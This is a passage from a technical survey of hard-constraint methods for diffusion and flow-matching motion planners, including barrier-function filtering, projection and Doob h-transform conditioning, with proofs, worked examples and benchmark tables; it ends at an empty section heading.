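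This program does not include the robot's dynamics. The sampler can move a point of the plan in any direction, which makes a single inequality easy to satisfy, but the result does not show that a robot can get from one state to the next. The rules must also have the form "always $b \ge 0$" for a differentiable $b$, which excludes STL's "eventually" and "until" operators.

### Local traps

Xiao and colleagues' robust-safe diffuser enforces the inequality from the first denoising step, which can leave states stuck in what they call local traps. Early in denoising, the states of a plan are scattered almost at random, and some land on the far side of an obstacle from the route that later emerges. Once such a state is in the allowed region, it can no longer pass through the obstacle to join its neighbours, so it ends up pinned to the obstacle's edge, at a distance from the previous state.

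A trapped plan obeys the rule at every listed state, but the line between two successive states may pass through the obstacle. A continuous sampler that keeps every state outside the obstacle and still produces routes on both sides must also produce some plans like this, because some plan between those routes has to cross the obstacle.

Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies, both of which let states cross the obstacle early in denoising. The relaxed-safe diffuser adds a penalized variable that loosens the inequality, and removes it near the end. In the maze experiments, the inequality was fully enforced only for roughly the last ten of 256 steps. The time-varying-safe diffuser replaces the rule with $b \ge \sigma_k$, where the threshold $\sigma_k$ starts below the margin of every noisy state and rises to zero by the last step. In effect, the obstacle grows from a point to full size.

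The conference version, *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports how often plans in the maze contained trapped states. With the robust variant, every plan had at least one. That share fell to 46% with the relaxed variant and 47% with the time-varying one, while 17% and 21% of plans, respectively, had two or more. When the relaxed variant corrected only the last ten steps, 39% of plans had at least one trapped state and 8% had two or more. The paper classifies the relaxed and time-varying variants as free of local traps, but in this test they only reduced trapping.

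### What the theorem proves

Under the 2023 theorem for the robust variant, the finished plan satisfies the rule "with almost probability 1" if the inequality holds at every denoising step. The proof has two cases, depending on whether a state starts inside or outside the allowed region. If it starts inside, Nagumo's argument applies and the guarantee is deterministic. But the plan starts as noise, so some states usually start outside.

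For those states, let $V = -b$ be the size of the violation. With a linear $\alpha$ the inequality becomes $\dot V \le -aV$, which implies

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,e^{-at}.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially but stays positive at every finite time, just as the state in the example moves from −0.4 to −0.2, −0.1 and −0.05 without reaching zero. So far, the proof shows only that the state approaches the edge.

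Xiao and colleagues rely on the sampler's noise to move a state the last short distance into the allowed region. They assume that a state close to the edge has some probability $p$ of jumping in at each step. With $j$ steps left, it gets in with probability $1-(1-p)^j$, which is almost 1 when $j$ is large. Once inside, it stays there by the first case of the proof.

This is weaker than satisfaction with probability one, since $1-(1-p)^j$ is below 1 for every finite $j$ unless $p = 1$. The proof also gives no lower bound on $p$. If the trained model tends to generate routes through the obstacle, its denoising updates keep pulling the state back in, and the noise that could move it out shrinks towards the end and is absent from the last step. Finally, the plan complies only if every state ends up in the safe set. Suppose 100 states start inside an obstacle, each with a 10% chance of escaping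 per step and 50 steps left. Each state fails to escape only about 0.5% of the time, but if the jumps are independent, all 100 escape only about 60% of the time.

The size of the remaining violation matters less in practice. The maze settings in the conference version are $a = 1$ and 256 steps, which make the exponential factor about $10^{-111}$, far too small for a computer to resolve next to ordinary coordinates.

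The conference version repairs the argument by aiming past the edge. It replaces $b$ in the inequality with $b-\gamma$ for a small positive margin $\gamma$, so the state approaches the line $b = \gamma$ instead of $b = 0$. After $K$ steps, the shortfall $\gamma - b$ is at most $(\gamma - b_K)e^{-aK}$, where $b_K$ is the starting value. If

$$\gamma \;\ge\; |\gamma - b_K|\,e^{-aK},$$

the shortfall is at most $\gamma$ and the final $b$ is at least zero. The theorem no longer mentions probability. For an elliptical obstacle, $b$ is never below −1, so after 256 steps the margin of 0.01 used in the maze is vastly more than enough, and even ten steps would suffice. Xiao and colleagues report that three corrected steps were enough in their tests. The theorem does not cover that case for a state near the obstacle's centre, which would need a margin of about 0.05.

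The time-varying variant never had this gap, because its threshold starts below every state's margin and Nagumo's argument applies from the first step.

In *MA-SafeDiffuser*, Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) suggest a different repair, a nonlinear $\alpha$ that corrects violations more strongly near the boundary. For example, if the violation shrinks at a rate $\sqrt V$ instead of $aV$, it reaches zero at time $2\sqrt{V(0)}$. But any $\alpha$ that brings the violation to zero in finite time must be infinitely steep at zero, and their theorem for planners that coordinate by exchanging messages assumes a bounded slope.

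#### Finite steps

All these proofs treat denoising as continuous motion, but a sampler takes a finite number of discrete steps. Suppose the rule is "stay inside a disc of radius 1", with $b = 1-\lVert s\rVert^2$, and the state is exactly on the edge. The inequality permits a move along the tangent, but a tangential step of length 0.1 takes the state outside the disc, where $b = -0.01$.

Ravish and colleagues derive a general bound for this error. If a step starts in the allowed region, it can end at worst at

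$$b \;\ge\; -\tfrac12 L\,u_{\max}^2\,\Delta^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $b$ changes and $u_{\max}$ limits the speed. In the disc example $L=2$, and the bound gives exactly −0.01. Their main text states the stronger result that $b$ stays at or above zero, and the main theorem uses it, but the proof in their appendix supports it only if $b$ is linear near the edge or the state keeps a small margin beforehand.

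For a round or elliptical obstacle, $b$ curves upwards, so a linear estimate made at the start of the step underestimates $b$, if anything, which is safe. The maze obstacles have these shapes, which may be one reason the experiments show no larger violations.

Shortening the steps does not make the continuous-time argument fully valid for a DDPM, because the velocity that the proof uses does not converge as the step length goes to zero. The noise in a step shrinks only with the square root of the step's length, so a step 100 times shorter has noise 10 times smaller and an apparent velocity 10 times larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge possible errors in estimating the denoising dynamics and suggest stochastic differential equations as a remedy.

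In the maze, each denoising step also counts as one unit of time in the exponent $aK$. With $a = 1$, a single step removes the whole violation at a flat boundary. The method is then nearly the same as projected diffusion, which moves each state directly into the allowed region.

#### When the program has no solution

The theorems assume that some velocity satisfies the inequality at every step. At the centre of an elliptical obstacle, none does, because the barrier function's gradient is zero there. Close to the centre, the required velocity can be very large. With the maze settings, a state one hundredth of a radius from the centre of a round obstacle would have to move about 50 radii in a single step.

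Several constraints can conflict even when allowed states are nearby. If three obstacles overlap and their centres surround a state that lies inside all of them, each inequality requires the state to move away from a different centre, and no velocity satisfies all three. Such states fill a region, so a sampler can land in one with positive probability. The relaxed variant avoids the conflict only while its inequalities remain relaxed.

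Xiao and colleagues say one can simply add an inequality for each rule. To save time, they also give an explicit formula that covers the two most pressing rules at each step. The formula cuts the maze planner's time per denoising step from 0.106 to 0.007 seconds, almost the same as for plain Diffuser, but it leaves any third rule unenforced at that step. Ravish and colleagues state a theorem that holds "with probability 1" for many simultaneous rules, but they assume each optimization problem has a solution.

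### Experiments

The experiments cover four tasks. In the maze, Xiao and colleagues placed two new obstacles, one elliptical and one closer to a rectangle, across routes in the training data. Two simulated legged robots, a walker and a hopper, had to keep their heads below a roof, and a robot arm had to keep its joints within limits. The three robot tasks also had a harder version of the rule that accounted for speed, so a legged robot rising quickly had to keep a larger distance from the roof.

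The table uses figures from the conference version and shows the lowest value of $b$ in 100 runs for the harder rule on each task. Negative values are violations. The scores measure performance after a controller has executed the plans.

| Task | Diffuser | Gradient guidance | Robust SafeDiffuser | Score, Diffuser | Score, SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.894 | −0.979 | 0.010 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
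| Walker | −4.891 | −0.326 | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Hopper | −1.862 | −0.524 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm | −0.065 | −0.053 | 0.069 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

SafeDiffuser was the only one of these methods with no violations, and it lost little performance. On the arm it even raised the score, perhaps because plans within the joint limits also avoid collisions between the arm's parts. Another method with guarantees, an invariant neural differential equation, satisfied both maze rules but scored −0.025 because it did not control the robot well enough to reach the goal.

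The 0.010 in three rows matches the margin $\gamma$ chosen for the maze, as expected if the worst states settle on the shifted boundary. The time-varying variant's lowest value was 0.003. Its threshold followed a smooth curve that stops 0.0067 short of the required final value, so the schedule used in the experiment does not quite meet the theorem's condition. Subtracting that shortfall from the 0.01 margin would give the observed 0.003.

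Without the margin, the 2023 version reported violations of $-2.384\times10^{-7}$ and $-4.768\times10^{-7}$ in the maze, $-6.706\times10^{-8}$ for the walker and $-5.960\times10^{-8}$ for the hopper. Xiao and colleagues suggested computational errors or the finite time steps as the cause. The sizes of these violations suggest rounding. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are spaced $2^{-24}$, or $5.960\times10^{-8}$, apart. The maze values are four and eight times this spacing, and the hopper's is equal to it. The maze barrier subtracts 1 from a number close to 1, which would leave a residue of this kind. Clipping states directly to the elliptical boundary left a violation of twice the spacing. All of these violate the rule as stated, though for an obstacle 1 m in radius they are less than a micrometre.

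### Certifying the executed path

The margins in the table describe planned states. In the LTLDoG experiments, most of SafeDiffuser's compliant plans broke the rule when a controller executed them. Ku and Lyu (2026) argue in *PC-Diffuser* that invariance along the denoising steps does not guarantee the safety of the path a vehicle follows, so they move the barrier condition back to physical time.

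PC-Diffuser corrects the model's current estimate of the clean plan at each denoising step. A tracking controller first converts the estimate into steering and acceleration for a simple vehicle model. The planner then simulates the drive moment by moment and changes the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier inequality for nearby vehicles. It does not change the steering, so the car keeps to its intended path and avoids collisions by slowing down or speeding up. The corrected drive replaces the estimate, and the next denoising step starts from it.

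Ku and Lyu tested this on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. From one test set, they selected the 68 scenarios in which the base planner collided.

| Method | Collisions | Driving score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gradient guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81.43% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.57% | 0.07 |
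| Predictive control with barriers | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

PC-Diffuser's rate is seven collisions in 68, whereas the other methods' percentages fit a total of 70, so the sets may differ slightly, but this cannot explain a gap of this size. On the full test set, which includes ordinary driving, the score also rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Applying the correction only once, at the end of denoising, raised the collision rate to 16.91%, and removing the vehicle model raised it to 21.32%. The repeated corrections take five times as long as the base planner and limit PC-Diffuser to two plans per second.

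Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that crowd the vehicle from all sides. Their proof that a suitable speed always exists relies on a stationary vehicle not reducing its own distance to other cars. But their formula for how that distance changes includes only the vehicle's own motion, so the proof does not cover another car driving into the stationary vehicle. The proof also assumes that the vehicle can switch to any speed immediately, though stopping within one time step may require impossibly hard braking.

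Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, treat barrier gradients as guidance only and give the task of enforcement to model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions under explicit constraints. Their barrier condition is designed for discrete time. It requires the margin at the next sampling instant to satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) - h(x_t) \ge -\alpha(h(x_t)), \qquad \alpha(r) < r \text{ for } r > 0,$$

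so a nonnegative margin remains nonnegative at every sampling instant, with no need for small steps. The gradient of this condition steers the denoising, together with a second gradient that attracts the plan to its goal. During the last ten of 20 denoising steps, an MPC solver then adjusts the plan to satisfy the robot's dynamics and keep $h \ge 0$.

The team tested a simulated robot arm with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of trials that reached the goal without breaking any constraint. CoBL uses barrier guidance without MPC, and DPCC uses MPC without barrier guidance. For DPCC, the table shows the result of the best variant in each setting.

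| Planner | Static obstacles | Moving, setting 1 | Moving, setting 2 | Moving, setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
| DPCC | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| D-SafeMPC | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

The combination helped most with moving obstacles, where Sayar and colleagues say a poor initial plan can prevent the solver from finding a solution. Guidance makes such failures less likely but cannot exclude them, so the plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only when the solver succeeds. The planner also requires the position of every obstacle over the planning horizon. In a test on a physical arm, the team reduced the robot's dynamic limits to 5% to minimise controller errors.

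MA-SafeDiffuser extends the original method to teams, with one barrier for each agent and one for each pair. By default, it enforces the barriers only on the first state of the plan and filters each action again before the agents move. Ravish and colleagues tested it in a grid of rooms connected by narrow doors. With a central planner, teams of two, four and eight agents averaged 9, 11 and 40 violations per episode, compared with 24, 43 and 87 without barriers. When each agent planned for itself using messages from its neighbours, the averages were 16, 45 and 71, compared with 23, 74 and 89 without barriers. All the teams reached their goals.

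Many of the remaining violations, which Ravish and colleagues describe as near misses with a wall, still break the rule that the theorem covers. The rule requires a clearance of 0.11 units, and the count includes only approaches closer than 0.09. The count also leaves out agents that come too close to one another, the hazard that the pairwise barriers address.

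## Projected diffusion: moving each sample back into the allowed set

Projection replaces a plan that breaks a rule with the nearest plan that obeys it. It puts the whole plan inside the allowed set at once, whereas SafeDiffuser only limits how each state may move during a denoising step. Projection can also enforce rules that link several states, such as a speed limit. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) is the founding work on projection for diffusion models and calls the method PDM.

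### The update and its guarantee

Let $C$ be the set of allowed plans. The projection of a plan $x$ is the closest member of that set,

$$P_C(x) = \arg\min_{y \in C} \lVert y - x\rVert^2 .$$

PDM uses a sampler that takes many small steps at each noise level. Each step moves the plan towards higher probability density, adds a little noise, and then projects:

$$x \leftarrow P_C\big(x + \gamma\, s_\theta(x,t) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\;\epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

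Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score (the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data), and the step size $\gamma$ shrinks as the noise level falls. Without the projection, this is ordinary Langevin sampling. Christopher and colleagues used 10 noise levels with 100 steps each, so one sample can require 1,000 projections.

The guarantee applies to convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their members. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in it, and standard solvers can find that point. Since PDM's last operation is a projection, its output lies in $C$ for every draw of the noise and any network, even an untrained one.

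Speed limits, a fixed start and goal, and "always stay inside this rectangular room" all give convex sets of plans. "Eventually reach the goal" usually doesn't, even if the goal region is convex. One plan may visit the goal only at time 1 and another only at time 2, and the average of the two may never visit it. Fixing the arrival time in advance makes the set convex but excludes plans that arrive at other times.

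The final projection alone would guarantee compliance. Christopher and colleagues justify the earlier projections with a theorem: after enough steps, a step from a projected point needs no larger correction, on average, than a step from an unprojected point. The proof treats the sampler as an optimiser heading for a single best point, which doesn't describe a planner with good routes on both sides of an obstacle. They also show that the corrections shrink towards zero along with the step size, because a step of length $\ell$ from an allowed plan cannot end more than $\ell$ away from the allowed set. The last projection therefore changes the plan very little.

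### Compliance with the wrong distribution

Suppose a model's output is a single standard normal number $x$ and the rule is $x \ge 1$. About 84% of samples fall below 1, and a final projection moves all of them to exactly 1. Conditioning on the rule instead discards those samples and rescales the remaining probability density, so the value 1 has probability zero. Both distributions satisfy the rule with probability one, but half of the conditional samples exceed 1.41, compared with 8% of the projected ones.

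If $x$ is the distance to a wall in metres, 84% of the projected routes have a robustness of exactly zero. They fail under the convention that requires a positive value. They pass under the convention that accepts zero, but any tracking error towards the wall would then break the rule. Projecting onto $x \ge 1.1$ would add a margin, but the routes would then pile up at 1.1.

Projecting throughout sampling can reduce the pile-up, because the noise in later steps moves samples off the boundary. In this example, running the sampler for a long time on the clean density with $\gamma = 0.01$ leaves about 14% of samples at exactly 1. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the share is about 1.5%, and the rest closely follow the conditional law. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) cites a general convergence result of this kind for convex sets and log-concave densities,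 which have a single peak. A diffusion sampler takes only a limited number of steps at each noise level, so it may stop well before converging.

Experiments by Christopher and colleagues also favour repeated projection. When they generated images of material microstructures with a prescribed porosity, a single projection at the end degraded the images too much for the application. PDM met the porosity target exactly, and its images were similar in quality to those from a model trained to take the target as an input.

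Projecting early in sampling has its own drawback, because the rule describes clean plans but the sampler applies it to noisy ones. For example, a clean value of 2 satisfies the rule $x \ge 1$, but at a noise level where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k} = 0.1$, its noisy version is 0.2 plus noise of standard deviation 0.995. About 79% of the time, this noisy value is below 1, and the projection changes a sample that needed no correction. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (Liang, 2025) makes this objection, and *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) warns that projection can pull samples towards the nearest allowed points and collapse their variety.

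### Projecting the predicted endpoint

Most recent methods project the network's prediction of the clean sample and then return to the current noise level. In flow matching, Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, do this for rules of the form $h(x) = 0$. At each step they run the flow to the end, which gives a predicted sample $x_1$, and correct it with

$$x_{\text{proj}} = x_1 - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} h(x_1),$$

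where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. This is an exact projection if $h$ is linear and an approximate one otherwise. They then move to the next time $t'$ on the straight line from the starting noise $x_0$ to the corrected endpoint, $(1-t')\,x_0 + t'\,x_{\text{proj}}$, and make a small further adjustment. If the rule still doesn't hold at the end, a full projection enforces it.

On five problems involving differential equations, the method satisfied the constraints to machine precision. It doesn't yet handle inequalities such as obstacle avoidance, but a robot's equations of motion are equalities. Projection has a clear advantage over rejection sampling for equality constraints, because a model with a continuous output distribution typically has zero probability of satisfying an exact equation, so rejection sampling would never accept a sample.

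In *HardFlow*, Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) also allow inequality constraints. They treat the corrections as control inputs to the flow and look for the smallest inputs that make the final sample satisfy the constraints. After several approximations, each step reduces to a constrained optimisation of the predicted endpoint. If there is no additional objective to minimise, this optimisation is a projection.

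Keeping corrections small still doesn't produce the conditional law. In the one-number example, the smallest change that makes a sample of −0.5 comply moves it to 1, so samples still pile up there. *ConicFlow* (2026) describes a theorem that the output distribution of a related method, TOCFlow, converges to a generalised projection of the original distribution as the penalty on control vanishes. *MintFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest change to an intermediate state that lets the remaining flow carry it to an allowed output. It reports that its samples stay much closer to the original distribution than those of other constrained methods.

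The same discrepancy occurs with linear equalities. Suppose a model generates two independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 3, and the rule requires them to be equal. Projection replaces both with their average, which has a standard deviation of 1.58. Under the conditional law, the standard deviation is 0.95, because the number with the smaller standard deviation has more influence. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (2026) finds a similar bias in samplers that enforce a linear rule during denoising but leave movement along the allowed set unchanged. Sampling from the conditional law requires a correction that accounts for probability as well as distance.

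Another option is to train the model to account for the later projection. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, argue that projection pushes samples into low-density regions because ordinary training ignores it. They include the projection in the training loss, so the network learns to make predictions that are accurate after correction. With the sampler of Utkarsh and colleagues, this training reduced the error on microstructure images from 0.50 to 0.37, and both versions satisfied the porosity rule exactly. On a wind-modelling task with a nonlinear rule, it cut the remaining violation from 0.0046 to 0.0004, but the generated winds matched the true variance less well.

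*Energy-Guided Transport for Projection-Free Physics-Informed Flow Matching* (2026) replaces projection with a smooth force towards the allowed set. This method is substantially faster than exact projection, but it has no final step that places the sample in the set.

### Obstacles

Avoiding an obstacle is a non-convex constraint, because the straight line between two safe points can cross the obstacle. A sample may therefore have more than one nearest allowed point. At the centre of a round obstacle, every point on the edge is equally close, and a tiny movement near the centre can switch the projection from one side to the other.

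Because of this jump, the projected planner in the earlier vehicle example always complies and still uses both sides of the obstacle equally, which no continuous generator can do. The vehicle passes the obstacle at a position between −1 and 1 and collides if the position is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. Projection moves 0.01 to 0.5 and −0.01 to −0.5. Only an output of exactly 0 has two nearest allowed points, and that output has probability zero. The 8% of routes that would have collided now pass exactly at the edge of the obstacle, half on each side.

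Projecting each state separately could make the trajectory jump across an obstacle, as SafeDiffuser's local traps do. Christopher and colleagues avoid this by requiring every line segment between successive positions to clear the obstacle. The solver must then adjust all the positions together, which is much harder.

Solvers for non-convex problems search locally. If the search ends at an allowed plan that isn't the nearest one, the plan still follows the rule and only its quality suffers. Worse, the search can get stuck at a plan that breaks the rule, as gradient guidance can.

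There may also be no allowed plan. For example, a robot limited to 1 m/s cannot reach a goal 10 m away within 8 seconds.

Li and colleagues state that HardFlow's output complies whenever the allowed set is non-empty. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) prove that a diffusion version of the method complies if the last optimisation has a feasible solution. Both theorems assume that the solver finds an allowed point when one exists. A final check that rejects violating plans would ensure that every released plan complies.

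### Results for a single robot

Christopher and colleagues tested PDM on two maps with new obstacles that made some of the training routes invalid. Single samples from PDM were collision-free 100% of the time on both maps, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% for an existing diffusion planner. Correcting the existing planner's output once with an optimisation solver did not change either of that planner's rates. When there are obstacles, the earlier projections therefore seem to improve compliance as well as quality, probably because the final projection starts from a nearly valid plan.

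Generating a trajectory took 383 seconds with projection and 0.56 seconds without it. Christopher and colleagues ran the solver on two CPU cores and say that the code was not optimised for speed. Rejection sampling draws from the planner's distribution conditioned on compliance, and at these timings it is also faster on average as long as at least one sample in 685 complies.

Giaretta and colleagues later compared projected diffusion with DiRecT, which projects the predicted clean plan at each denoising step and shifts the noisy plan accordingly. They gave every constrained method an approximate model of the robot's dynamics and ran 100 trials per task. The table shows how often the executed route, rather than the plan, was safe.

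| Planner | Safe, broad maze | Safe, narrow maze | Safe, robot arm | Sampling time in seconds (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 0% | 88% | 3.6, 3.6, 6.6 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 4% | 0% | 37% | 149, 510, 19 |
| Projected diffusion | 22% | 78% | 77% | 46, 113, 1.4 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% | 18, 98, 0.7 |

Projected diffusion was safe in most narrow-maze runs, but its average score for reaching the goal was 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT. On the robot arm, it was less safe than gradient guidance, which offers no guarantees. The safety failures include both tracking errors and plans for which the solver found no valid solution, and the safety rates don't separate the two.

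On a block-pushing task with a speed limit, which is a convex constraint, both DiRecT and an earlier projection method kept every sample within the limit. Planners without projection did so in 59–65% of samples.

### Several robots

Planning for several robots at once adds a non-convex rule for every pair, since no two robots may come too close. *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* (Liang, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain projection usually cannot solve such problems. Its planner, SMD, uses the augmented Lagrangian method. SMD keeps the convex rules (start, goal and speed limit) as strict constraints and turns the collision rules into penalties, then alternates between optimising the plan and strengthening the penalties until the remaining violation is below a tolerance.

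With nine robots on maps with 20 obstacles, SMD succeeded in 96% of 250 tests. MMD, which combines diffusion with a search over conflicts between robots, succeeded in 27%, and EECBS, a classical grid-based search, succeeded in 93%. EECBS did better than SMD on two maps modelled on real buildings, with 99% against 96% in connected rooms and 100% against 93% among warehouse shelves, though its paths were longer. The team had checked that every test had a solution, so none of SMD's failures were due to impossible problems.

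The main limitation is speed. In *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Liang, Koenig and Fioretto (2025) report that SMD found no solution for 12 robots within 15 minutes on any of their four map types. Their planner, DGD, first solves a simplified problem on a grid and divides the free space into convex regions. It then separately generates the part of each route within each region, where projection is fast, and uses the slower collision repair only where it finds a violation.

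| Map | SMD, 6 robots | DGD, 6 robots | DGD, 18 robots | DGD success, 18 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 254 s | 12 s | 66 s | 96% |
| Dense | 287 s | 12 s | 48 s | 76% |
| Rooms | 181 s | 39 s | 219 s | 100% |
| Shelves | 274 s | 65 s | 325 s | 84% |

Both planners solved every six-robot problem. DGD also produced routes for 100 robots among 104 obstacles, but with six robots its paths were 10–21% longer than SMD's, and robots sometimes change speed abruptly where two regions meet. The theory also treats the regions as independent, but two robots on opposite sides of a border can be close enough to collide, and a repair that examines each region separately would miss this.

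*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) instead plans for one robot at a time. It includes barrier conditions in the projection and uses a search to resolve conflicts between the robots' routes.

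## Exact conditioning with the Doob h-transform

The h-transform, which comes from Joseph Doob's work on conditioned random motion in the 1950s, is meant to sample from the conditional law, as rejection sampling does, but without discarding failed plans. Projection also avoids discarding plans, by making each one comply, but it distorts the distribution. The h-transform adds a correction to each denoising step that depends on how likely the unfinished plan is to comply. With the exact correction, the constraint holds with probability one. In practice the correction has to be learned, and this generally loses the guarantee.

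### The correction term

Treat denoising as a continuous random motion,

$$dY_t = f(t,Y_t)\,dt + g(t)\,dB_t,$$

which starts as pure noise at time 0 and ends as a finished plan at time $T$. The trained network supplies the drift $f$, $B$ is Brownian motion, and $g$ sets the strength of the noise. Let $C$ be the set of allowed plans, and define

$$h(t,y) = \Pr(Y_T \in C \mid Y_t = y),$$

the probability that a plan now at $y$ will end in the allowed set. At the final time, $h$ is 1 inside $C$ and 0 outside.

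Suppose the sampler moves from $y$ to $y'$ in a short time $\delta$ with density $p(y' \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, the density of the same move among runs that end in $C$ is

$$p(y' \mid y)\;\frac{h(t+\delta,\,y')}{h(t,\,y)}.$$

For small $\delta$, $p$ is a normal density with variance $g^2\delta$, and the ratio is roughly proportional to $e^{(y'-y)\cdot\nabla \log h}$. Multiplying a normal density by such an exponential keeps its variance and moves its mean by $g^2\delta\,\nabla\log h$. The compliant runs therefore follow

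$$dY_t = \big(f + g^2\,\nabla \log h\big)\,dt + g\,dB_t .$$

Over a whole run, the ratios multiply and all the intermediate values of $h$ cancel, which leaves $h(T,y_T)/h(0,y_0)$. If the sampler also draws its starting noise with density proportional to $h(0,y_0)$ times the original density, the total weight of a run is

$$\frac{h(0,y_0)}{\Pr(C)}\cdot\frac{h(T,y_T)}{h(0,y_0)} = \frac{\mathbf 1\{y_T\in C\}}{\Pr(C)} .$$

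The Doob h-transform removes every run that violates the specification and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the output follows exactly the original distribution conditioned on satisfying the specification. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) proves this in continuous time, using a limiting argument for the last instant.

The exact correction leads into $C$ with probability one from any start where $h$ is positive, so a wrong starting distribution over such starts changes only the distribution of compliant plans. Suppose that, without the correction, half the noise inputs lead to a compliant plan 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Under the conditional law, inputs from the first half are nine times as likely as inputs from the second, but a sampler that starts from plain noise draws from both halves equally often.

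Practical samplers start from plain noise anyway. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes a result that starting this way is correct for every target only if the original sampler's output is independent of its starting noise. A diffusion sampler with a long enough noise schedule nearly meets this condition.

For the Gaussian noise of a DDPM, Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, write the correction as

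$$\nabla \log h = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\Big(\mathbb E[x_0 \mid x_k,\, x_0\in C] - \mathbb E[x_0 \mid x_k]\Big).$$

The push points from the average of all the clean plans that $x_k$ could become to the average of the compliant ones. If every possible plan is compliant, as in the earlier toy data, the two averages are equal and the push is zero.

### Brownian motion that must end above zero

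Take a sampler with no drift and $g = 1$, so that $Y$ is Brownian motion, and start it at 0. The rule is that it must end above zero. From position $y$ with time $T-t$ left, the endpoint is normal with mean $y$ and variance $T-t$, so

$$h(t,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{\sqrt{T-t}}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-t}}\,\frac{\Phi'(u)}{\Phi(u)}, \quad u = \frac{y}{\sqrt{T-t}} .$$

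The table shows how the correction changes as time runs out.

| Time left | $h$ at −0.5 | Correction at −0.5 | Correction at 0 | Correction at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 6.35 | 2.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 51.9 | 7.98 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | $10^{-56}$ | 502 | 25.2 | 0 (to 50 decimal places) |

As $t$ approaches $T$, the correction fades to zero if the process is on the correct side of zero. On the wrong side, it grows without bound and approaches $|y|/(T-t)$, the speed needed to reach zero in the remaining time. Conditioning Brownian motion to end at an exact point $y$ gives a similar drift, which Mirafzali and Marinescu give as $(y-z)/(T-t)$ from position $z$.

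The correction is unbounded but modest on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the conditional law of whole runs from the original law is $\log(1/\Pr(C))$, which is $\log 2$, or 0.69, here. When the starting point is fixed, this divergence equals half the expected integral of $g^2|\nabla\log h|^2$ over a conditioned run. The very large values in the table occur at states that conditioned runs almost never visit, because smaller corrections earlier in the run have already moved them away.

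When the process is simulated in finite steps, some runs violate the specification even with the exact formula. Suppose the process is at 0 with one step of length $\delta$ left. The correction moves the mean of the last step to $0.80\sqrt\delta$, which is exactly the average of the compliant endpoints. The step still adds its full noise of standard deviation $\sqrt\delta$, so it ends below zero 21% of the time. If the state before the last step follows the exact conditional law and $T = 1$, the overall violation rate is about 2% with 100 equal steps and 0.7% with 1,000.

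### Why a bounded push cannot rule out violations

Let $P$ be the law of the original sampler's runs and $Q$ the law after someone adds a drift $g\,\theta_t$. Girsanov's theorem gives the factor by which the added drift changes the probability of each run:

$$\frac{dQ}{dP} = \exp\!\left(\int_0^T \theta_t\cdot dB_t - \frac12\int_0^T |\theta_t|^2\,dt\right).$$

If the added drift is bounded and the noise strength $g$ stays above some positive level, then $|\theta_t|\le M$ for some finite $M$. The factor is then positive for almost every run, so any event with positive probability under $P$ also has positive probability under $Q$. If violations have positive probability under $P$, a bounded correction can therefore make them rare but cannot reduce their probability to zero.

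The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a number. If the original sampler violates the rule with probability $q$, the guided one does so with probability at least

$$q^2 e^{-M^2T}.$$

This is usually far below the true rate. In the Brownian example with $T=1$, a push of at most $M$ raises the endpoint by at most $M$, so the violation probability is at least $\Phi(-M)$. That is 16% for $M=1$, 0.13% for $M=3$ and about three in ten million for $M=5$. A bounded push, such as the capped nudges in the traffic planner of Zhong and colleagues, may therefore be good enough for many purposes, but it cannot guarantee that the output satisfies the specification with probability one.

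With finitely many steps, the limit is stricter because it applies even to unbounded corrections. If the sampler computes its correction before it draws the noise, the correction only shifts the mean of a normal distribution, which has positive density everywhere. A correction at DDPM's last step could still force compliance because that step adds no noise, but the correction would then act as a projection.

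### Samplers outside this limit

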